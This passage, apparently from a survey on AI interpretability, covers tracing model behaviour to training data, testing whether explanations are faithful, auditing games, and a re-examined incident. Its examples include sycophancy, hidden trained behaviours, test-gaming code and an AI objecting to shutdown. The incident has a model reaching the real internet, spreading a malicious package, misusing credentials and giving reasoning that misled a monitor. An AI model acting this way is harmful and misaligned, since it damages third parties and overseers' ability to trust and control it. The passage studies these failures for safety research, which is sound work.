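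*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. One of the tests that Yang and colleagues used also counts abandoned correct answers, but on that test the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

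The tests put the model under different amounts of pressure. Blank and colleagues challenged it once on multiple-choice questions, while Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals on mathematical and medical questions. The model may have given way so often under heavy pressure that a later increase was hard to detect. Both teams found that preference training slightly reduced this behavior in another model, Tülu 3. An investigator should therefore measure the anomaly under the conditions in which users encountered it, since a related test may point to a different training stage.

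Blank and colleagues also tested the cause by retraining. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every preferred reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts and replies were identical in both runs, so the labels must account for nearly all of the difference.

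### Matching outputs to training text

Once investigators suspect a stage, they can search its data for the responsible examples. The simplest search looks for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that compares a reply with all the training text of the OLMo models, which runs to trillions of tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) sets out the steps:

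1. From each position in the reply, find the longest passage that occurs word for word in the training text.
2. Estimate how rare each passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keep the rarest.
3. Retrieve documents that contain these passages.

OLMoTrace also merges overlapping passages, so a highlighted passage may not occur anywhere in the data. If "a little goblin in" and "goblin in your code" both have matches, the tool could highlight "a little goblin in your code" even though no document contains the whole phrase.

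A match shows where the model could have seen the words, but not that this text caused the reply. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, so removing the matched one would change nothing. The match may also miss the part of the reply that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Even if the training text supplied the wording of the reasoning, it may not explain the decision.

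Text matching can also miss the true source of an output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often loses the source of a longer piece of code if someone has renamed the variables, because renaming breaks the matching text into short passages that many documents share. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 was harder to trace, because no search for examples of the behavior could have found its cause. When Blank and colleagues searched the model's preference data, they found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not wrongly give in in any of them.

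Searches work better when investigators know what kind of fault to look for, as with the mismatched translations that caused Claude to reply in the wrong language.

### Ranking examples by their effect on activations

A training example can teach a behavior without sharing any words with the output. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for such examples by comparing activations. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The model almost never did this before preference training, but afterward it did so in 7.6% of replies to their test prompts.

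They ran a harmful reply and a refusal to the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations of the refusal from those of the harmful reply. Averaged over 150 prompts, this gives a direction *v* for the behavior. For each pair *d* in the training data, they subtracted the activations of the rejected reply from those of the preferred one, which gives a direction *v<sub>d</sub>*. The score measures how closely the two directions agree:

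score(*d*) = (*v* · *v<sub>d</sub>*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*v<sub>d</sub>*‖)

Most of the highest-scoring pairs involved harmful requests, where the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused. The developers had collected replies from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and nobody had deliberately added these pairs.

To check the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs from the dataset of 378,341, or swapped their labels, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the resulting rate of harmful replies for several ranking methods.

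| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Language model rating toxicity | $500 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Activations | $30 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing pairs at random barely helped, so the identified pairs contributed to the behavior. The best method depends on how many pairs the developer is willing to change. For 3,000 pairs, simply using a language model to find toxic replies worked better than using the activations.

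The same method failed on the sycophancy in OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, with little effect. They conclude that the signal was spread over the whole dataset, as a slight difference in style between the two models that wrote the replies. In such a case, the explanation is a property of the data as a whole, so a list of the worst examples would be misleading.

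### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if its developers added or removed one training example, without actually retraining it. Let *f* be the log-probability of the odd reply, *L*(*z*) the loss on a training text *z*, and *θ* the model's weights. The influence of *z* is:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*) · *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The gradient ∇*L* measures how the loss on *z* changes with each weight, which determines the direction in which training on *z* moves the weights. The Hessian *H*, a table of second derivatives, measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists that move. The gradient ∇*f* converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the reply's log-probability. In a model with a single weight, if ∇*f* is 2, ∇*L* is −0.5 and *H* is 4, the influence is −2 × (−0.5) / 4 = 0.25. With 1,000 training texts, adding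 one more copy of *z* would raise the log-probability by about 0.25 / 1,000, and removing *z* would lower it by the same amount.

The formula assumes that training has reached the one best setting of the weights, but large networks have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore replaces *H* with the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that is always usable. The result describes a small adjustment to the finished model, which can differ from what full retraining would produce.

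The size of the Hessian is the other obstacle. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> entries. Their method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, it stores about 21 million numbers instead of 16 trillion.

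Even then, someone has to compute a gradient for every training text, which takes as much computation as pre-training the model. Grosse and colleagues either selected 10,000 texts that shared words with the prompt and reply, or searched a larger sample for dozens of replies at once. Selecting by shared words takes little computation but misses texts related only in meaning, which can be the most interesting ones. When an AI assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential text for the largest model was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing".

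Such finds are suggestive, but a reader can see a connection in almost any text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test. They trained small models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. A good tracing method should rank those sentences at the top for these questions.

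For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, though many of the others were related, like "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. A keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three patterns.

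Sindlinger and colleagues got these figures by subtracting each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. For two of the four patterns, the influence on the right answer alone was not enough. An investigator can make the same subtraction with the odd reply and the expected one. Checking the ranking by retraining takes the most compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a related study of grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU hours for it.

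When a model learns a habit from a reward, as with the goblins, the training examples are replies that the model itself wrote during reinforcement learning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether gradient methods can find the replies responsible for a habit. Nautiyal rewarded a small model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an earlier, similar experiment, leaving the rewarded replies out of training had reduced this behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random replies had no effect, which showed that the rewarded replies contributed to the behavior.

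The methods picked out the right replies more than four times as often as chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the behavior, did about as well. Both mostly identified the steps at which the model had learned anything at all. When Nautiyal compared individual replies to the same prompt, the results changed from one training run to the next, and even between two sets of replies from the same model.

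## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Nautiyal could judge the gradient methods because he had planted the habit himself and therefore knew the true cause. In a deployed system, nobody knows the true cause in advance, so researchers instead measure something that should correlate with faithfulness, such as whether the explanation helps people predict what the model does when its input changes.

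### Why human judgment is the wrong test

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model, so ratings measure only how plausible the explanation seems. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect how people think the task should be done, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well.

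Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the answers with highlighted words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

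They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

For example, Karvonen and colleagues attributed a coding error in Gemma to a function's parameter names. Gemma made the error in about 87% of responses when the names were `max` and `min`, 57% with `upper` and `lower`, and 20% with `range` and `offset`, so the names clearly matter. But the error rate also fell, to 43%, when the prompt kept `max` and `min` and asked Gemma to look for bugs, so the explanation is largely faithful but incomplete.

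### Removing the cited part or keeping only that part

When an explanation points to part of the input, researchers can test that part directly. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, made two measures popular. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability of output *y* for input *x*, and let *r* be the part that the explanation cites:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *r*)

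sufficiency = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *r* alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the cited part should make the output much less likely. Its sufficiency score should be close to zero, because the cited part should produce the output by itself. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the part is sufficient. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both measures.

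The chatbot with the Lisbon address and the Portuguese phone number shows why both measures are necessary. In the table, the customer's question always stays in the prompt.

| How the phrases work | Explanation cites | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Address | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | Both phrases | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | Address | 0.9 | 0.9 |
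| Both are necessary | Both phrases | 0.9 | 0 |

Only the explanation that cites both phrases does well on both measures. But an explanation that cited the entire prompt would score just as well, so a fair comparison has to limit how much text an explanation may cite.

*ERASER* also includes snippets that people marked as supporting each answer, and researchers often use such snippets as the standard for a model's explanations. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* points out a contradiction in this practice. A model may rely on words that no person would choose, so a method that imitates human explanations may score poorly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

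Both measures were designed for explanations that highlight text. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends them to written explanations, but it is hard to say which words to delete when the explanation is that Gemma relied more on the names than on the arithmetic. It is easier to test that explanation by checking its predictions.

### Predicting behavior on changed inputs

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers no, the explanation has misdescribed how the model decides. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this test counterfactual simulatability. They measure an explanation's precision:

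precision = changed questions where the model answers as the reader expected / changed questions where the explanation led the reader to expect an answer

Explanations from the models of 2023 had low precision, and the more plausible ones were not more precise. This is direct evidence for keeping human ratings out of the measurement.

Precision doesn't show how much the reader learned from the explanation, because the reader might have predicted the same answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in two phases. A predictor *P* sees the original input *x*, the model's answer *y* and the changed input *x*′, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again after reading the explanation *e*:

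uplift = accuracy of *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′) − accuracy of *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

Uplift is the improvement an investigator gains from a tool or explanation over working without it. If the predictor is right on 70 of 100 changed inputs without the explanation and on 78 with it, the uplift is 8 percentage points.

The predictor can be a person or a language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write self-explanations, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. A single uplift figure therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

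### CHIVE's test of three interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues used the same approach to test whether activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs give an investigator more information than the transcript does. They took up to four claims from each CHIVE investigation, each stating that a particular edit to the prompt would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, the same cutoffs as before. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had considered each of those edits worth testing.

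They then removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not reproduce. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma 3 27B.

In the baseline condition, Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the transcript, the description of the behavior and the proposed edit, and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In each of the other conditions, it could also call one tool up to five times. With the activation oracle, it could ask about a stretch of the transcript. With the NLA or the SAE, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returned a description of each activation, and the SAE returned the labels of the 15 most active features. Claude could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because either would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

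The table gives the AUROC for Opus and two other predictors, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any uplift, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the model under study, when Opus was allowed more calls or shown more tokens, and when the researchers restored all the claims they had filtered out. Overnight attempts by Claude Fable 5 to improve each tool's prompts and settings also failed.

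The researchers tested whether the tools had failed to help only because the transcript already gave the answer away. They took transcripts in which Qwen3-8B had reasoned in writing and kept only the 933 claims that the baseline predictor was unsure about. The baseline AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still did not help.

With the NLA, Opus changed its yes/no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so it was not ignoring the tools. More than four fifths of these changes were toward "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, an overall loss of about 2 points.

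### What the tool outputs left out

The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit targeted and the behavior, but they hardly ever connected the two. A language model that read them found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Running the NLA on every token of the transcript raised this to only 1.2%.

Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the descriptions contained some information about causes. But most of it was already visible in the transcript, and combining the clues with the baseline predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

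In one case the NLA's descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what goals people set for their channels on Twitch, a video streaming site. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name was a default value in the description of an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using the name when the default changed. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions near the name were about famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

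In another case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. None of the NLA's descriptions distinguished models that can generate text from models that cannot, and this omission helped Opus correctly infer that the edit would change nothing.

### Could someone have guessed the causes?

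Many researchers use these tools to suggest hypotheses, which they then test with other methods. CHIVE's main test doesn't measure how well the tools suggest hypotheses, because each claim already names a possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues therefore went back to four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to explain a behavior. They described each behavior without its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, for the five most likely explanations. Both models' training data ended before the NLA results came out. The table shows in how many of ten attempts the cause was among the first three guesses.

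| Behavior | Cause found with the NLA | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to English in Russian | Prompts translated into English, responses left untranslated | 10 | 6 |
| Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492 | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model planned the rhyme in advance | 8 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer after reasoning correctly | The model had memorized a wrong answer in training | 10 | 10 |

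Causes that look like discoveries can therefore be fairly easy to guess. The test may exaggerate how easy, because the people who wrote its descriptions already knew the answers. But the early signs of Russian in the NLA's descriptions gave Anthropic's researchers a specific reason to suspect the training data over other causes, which a list of guesses would not have done.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always find a roughly correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses. If they are right, investigators mostly need help choosing between hypotheses, and the tools gave no uplift on that task. The tools could still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual descriptions.

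### Auditing games

Researchers can also plant the cause themselves so that they know what it is. In an auditing game, they train a hidden behavior into a model and test whether an uninformed investigator can find it. Tools that read activations have done better in these games, though their record is mixed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed faults in reward models, the models that score replies during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because its training documents described an invented Oxford study in which reward models preferred such recipes. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented faults. With an NLA, the investigator could succeed without seeing any training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. The NLA did not help when the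 investigator could search only the pre-training data, because the investigator often found the invented study there almost immediately.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger game with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors and was trained not to reveal it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behavior in 35.5% of runs.

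Some tools helped a lot in particular cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. The SAE's features pointed to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy.

The average results are weaker. In models given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, five tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The tools made almost no difference when the models had learned it from example conversations. In models given the stronger kind of training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

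The best tool raised the overall success rate to 58.0% without reading activations. It used another language model to write many different openings, which the model under study then continued as plain text.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that recognized the test cases. An SAE gave the investigator features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating.

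### Why the tools do better on planted behaviors

One likely reason is that planting a behavior leaves traces that ordinary training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with extra training on narrow subjects in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original version on web text unrelated to those subjects, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference reflected the subject of the extra training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary".

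An investigator with this information identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only chat. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues suggest that when every training example is about the same subject, a model learns to represent that subject all the time.

The training method matters even when the behavior is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation was about the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared at a similar rate. They then used activation oracles on prompts unrelated to the habits and measured how often an investigator could identify the habit from the oracle's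 answers.

The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on average across the directly trained models. It succeeded only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked the habit into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how an accidental habit arises, and 16.3% of the time for models trained to imitate the replies of another model with the habit. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that much of the usual training data for planted habits has an unnatural style, which the imitating models never encounter in training.

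It is less clear what makes a habit readable. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten on the subject was enough to weaken the traces considerably. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of the two kinds of text and found no consistent effect.

The two kinds of test also require an investigator to find different things. In an auditing game, the clue is often a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. If a model gives hints about a secret word, for example, the investigator can look for the word among concepts that are active just before the reply and absent from the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is in the prompt, along with many other things that the model represents. Seeing that Gemma represents `max` and `min` is little help, because it would represent them whether or not they caused the error.

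Another possible reason is that CHIVE's predictors could only read activations, while investigators in auditing games can follow up a clue by questioning the model. Such questioning probably helped with the model that was skeptical of AI laws. But the investigator used by Minder and colleagues identified 82% of the training purposes without questioning the models, although it had sample replies from steered models. Szablewski and colleagues' oracles also revealed many planted habits by reading only activations, though they had the advantage of comparing each model with its version from before the training.

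The simplicity of most CHIVE behaviors may also have contributed to the failure. In a post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may have more distinct representations of more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader. Nobody has tested this. But simplicity alone doesn't explain the failure well, because the tools often found a habit of mentioning submarines, which is at least as simple.

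### What the CHIVE result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues describe their test as a stand-in for the situations where developers most need these tools. Developers tend to use them for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model knew that its cleanup code was hiding misconduct. The test does not show whether the tools work on such questions.

But a claim about a model's beliefs often implies a claim about what caused its behavior. If a tool suggests that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the bypass as wrong. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" until the tools improve results on tests like theirs. They also point out that most case studies in developers' system cards don't include what a careful reader could have learned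 from the transcript alone, so outsiders can't tell how much the tool added.

The cause of the failure is also uncertain. Activations may not contain enough information about what causes what, in which case investigators would need to examine the network's weights or the connections between its parts. Or the information may be there and better tools could extract it.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, think interpretability could do more than explain known errors. Ordinary tests measure a model's outputs, so they can miss a model that gives acceptable answers for bad reasons. Interpretability can find such cases, they argue, only if claims about a model's internal workings are falsifiable, hold up across repeated analyses and different kinds of input, and predict behavior that nobody has yet observed.

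One example is translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the model must choose a gender and picks the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that one unit in the network causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor. The unit might represent doctors, which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or it might simply represent men. Both explanations fit the training data, but they predict different activity in the unit when the sentence is about a man who is not a doctor.

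Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. They rate SAEs as possibly testable and possibly predictive, but not reproducible, partly because the features an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it. In one case they cite, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in data formatted as chats, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

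## How one serious incident was explained and re-explained

In July 2026, Anthropic had a practical reason to ask whether a model knew it was doing harm. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, so Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic published one explanation of that incident on July 30 and a different one on September 9, after running experiments on the same transcript.

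### The first explanation

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, Mythos 5 was in a simulation without internet access, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look. But a misconfiguration had given the model internet access. It published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, expecting the exercise's fictional company to install it, but fifteen real systems installed it instead. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a security company's database.

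Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. (The harness is the software that runs the test.) Its evidence came mainly from the model's chain of thought. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the computers gave the year as 2026. When security scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted actors.

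Even in July, Anthropic said that the model had gone further than a well-behaved model should, whatever it believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited its first analysis. It now attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

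When the company explained the incident in July, it was in effect comparing Mythos 5 with a model that knows its target is real. In September, it was in effect comparing Mythos 5 with a careful model that has the same evidence. A false belief explains the first contrast, but it explains the second only if a careful model would have believed the same thing and acted on it in the same way.

### Could the model tell that the internet was real?

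Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to fresh instances of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real one. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated an output as evidence of a real system only three times, or about 1% of the time. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

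Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence, but something in its context, not necessarily a bias, kept it from doing so. The fresh instances were asked a direct question and had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would have taken a realistic website for a good imitation, at least for a while.

The statement cannot excuse the belief for long, though. Suppose it made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After *n* independent signs, the odds that the internet is real are:

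2<sup>*n*</sup> / 99

Seven signs bring these odds to 128/99, slightly better than even. In practice, the signs are not independent, because one very thorough simulation would account for many of them at once. Still, Mythos 5 reached the internet around action 30 of almost 1,900 and never systematically tested whether what it had reached was real.

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing.

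The early answers are the best evidence that the model knowingly took a risk, although the question may have prompted a thought the model would not otherwise have had. The later answers depended heavily on the text in the model's context. The rate jumped from near zero to about 40% after the software replaced the long conversation with a summary for the second time, around action 1,690, even though a new summary changes nothing about the outside world.

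### Did the belief make a difference?

If the model attacked because it believed the system was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. To test this, Anthropic edited the text just before two points in the transcript and let the model continue for five turns. Some edits added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate information, and others added signs that it was simulated.

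At action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs without the signs of a real system and 88% of runs with them. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs in both versions. At action 58, before it had done anything harmful, it acted outside the test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, again with no clear difference between the two versions.

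This result is strong evidence against the July explanation, because the model's statements changed and its behavior did not. But a model may write that a target might be real and still rate that as unlikely. When the investigators asked at the end of these runs whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it answered yes 17% of the time after the signs of a real system, 10% with no edit, and 3% after the signs of a simulation. The margins of error are wide, and those for the first two figures overlap. The edits evidently changed what the model wrote about its surroundings much more than what it wrote about harm.

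The behavior did change when the investigators made a blunter edit, adding a line to a tool output that said the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service or a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation was therefore partly right, since certainty that the host was real would have stopped the original course of action. The behavior was reckless because Mythos 5 went ahead despite a strong possibility that the host was real. The added line may also have worked partly by implying that the host was outside the scope of the exercise.

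Telling the model what was in scope had a large effect of its own. The investigators inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between that message and the action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity are enough to override an instruction. This may also help explain the biased reading of evidence, since a model already committed to a plan would tend to fit new evidence to it. A simpler possible explanation for the figures is that the model gives the latest message the most weight, whatever comes in between. Filling the three turns with unrelated work would help distinguish between the two explanations.

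### Answers that contradicted each other

The model's answers about harm also varied with who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when invited to write a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But an invitation to write privately might also encourage speculation, so the private answers were not necessarily more honest. The difference shows that something other than the evidence influenced the answers.

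When the model wrote that there was some chance of harm, often as a hedge such as "10% chance", the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted the statement and wrote that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At action 81, for example, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it described this figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

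The model had received no new evidence when it lowered its estimate, and the lower number allowed it to continue, though people also revise careless estimates when challenged. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### What the internal readings added

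The investigators then looked for signs that the activations did not match the text. One of their tools, the template lens, measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. The sentences that described the environment as simulated contained no hedging words such as "probably" or "perhaps", but the lens detected such words at 11.6% of token positions in them, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

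They also used NLAs, which describe activations in words. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. But NLAs often produce false statements, and some of the descriptions are ambiguous. One stated that a "real" payment page had loaded, which may mean only that the page worked.

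Another sign came from the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told the investigators that its actions were harmless. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalizing, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the NLA may simply have been describing that text.

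The company calls these results inconclusive by themselves and says they "weakly" suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That assessment seems right. The internal readings are consistent with the contradictory answers, but alone they would give the September explanation little support.

### How the investigators ranked their methods

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and internal readings, which are sensitive to details of the setup and leave more room for interpretation.

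This order is surprising because the July explanation had come from trusting the chain of thought. Both favored methods work only if the model accurately and honestly reports why it acted, and the investigators had found reasons to doubt that Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the chain of thought misled the monitor as well. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%.

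Resampling has weaknesses too. A Claude model had to invent the tool results in the longer reruns, and the edits may have looked out of place. The investigators also restarted the model partway through the run, so some of the misbehavior may have been a continuation of behavior already in the transcript. They used language models to grade most of the outputs and could not check every grade by hand.

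Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the resampling experiments, because a grader that is slightly too strict affects both sides of a comparison. The rise from 11% to 88% is therefore more reliable than the finding that 72% of the reasoning treated an output as simulated. For the same reason, resampling deserves more weight than the company's own ranking gives it, at least on questions of cause. The chain of thought was still a useful source of hypotheses, since the investigators probably would not have edited the certificates if the model had not written about them.

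They also disagreed among themselves about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The experiments show which changes to the input stopped the model, but they do not settle that disagreement.

### The other two incidents

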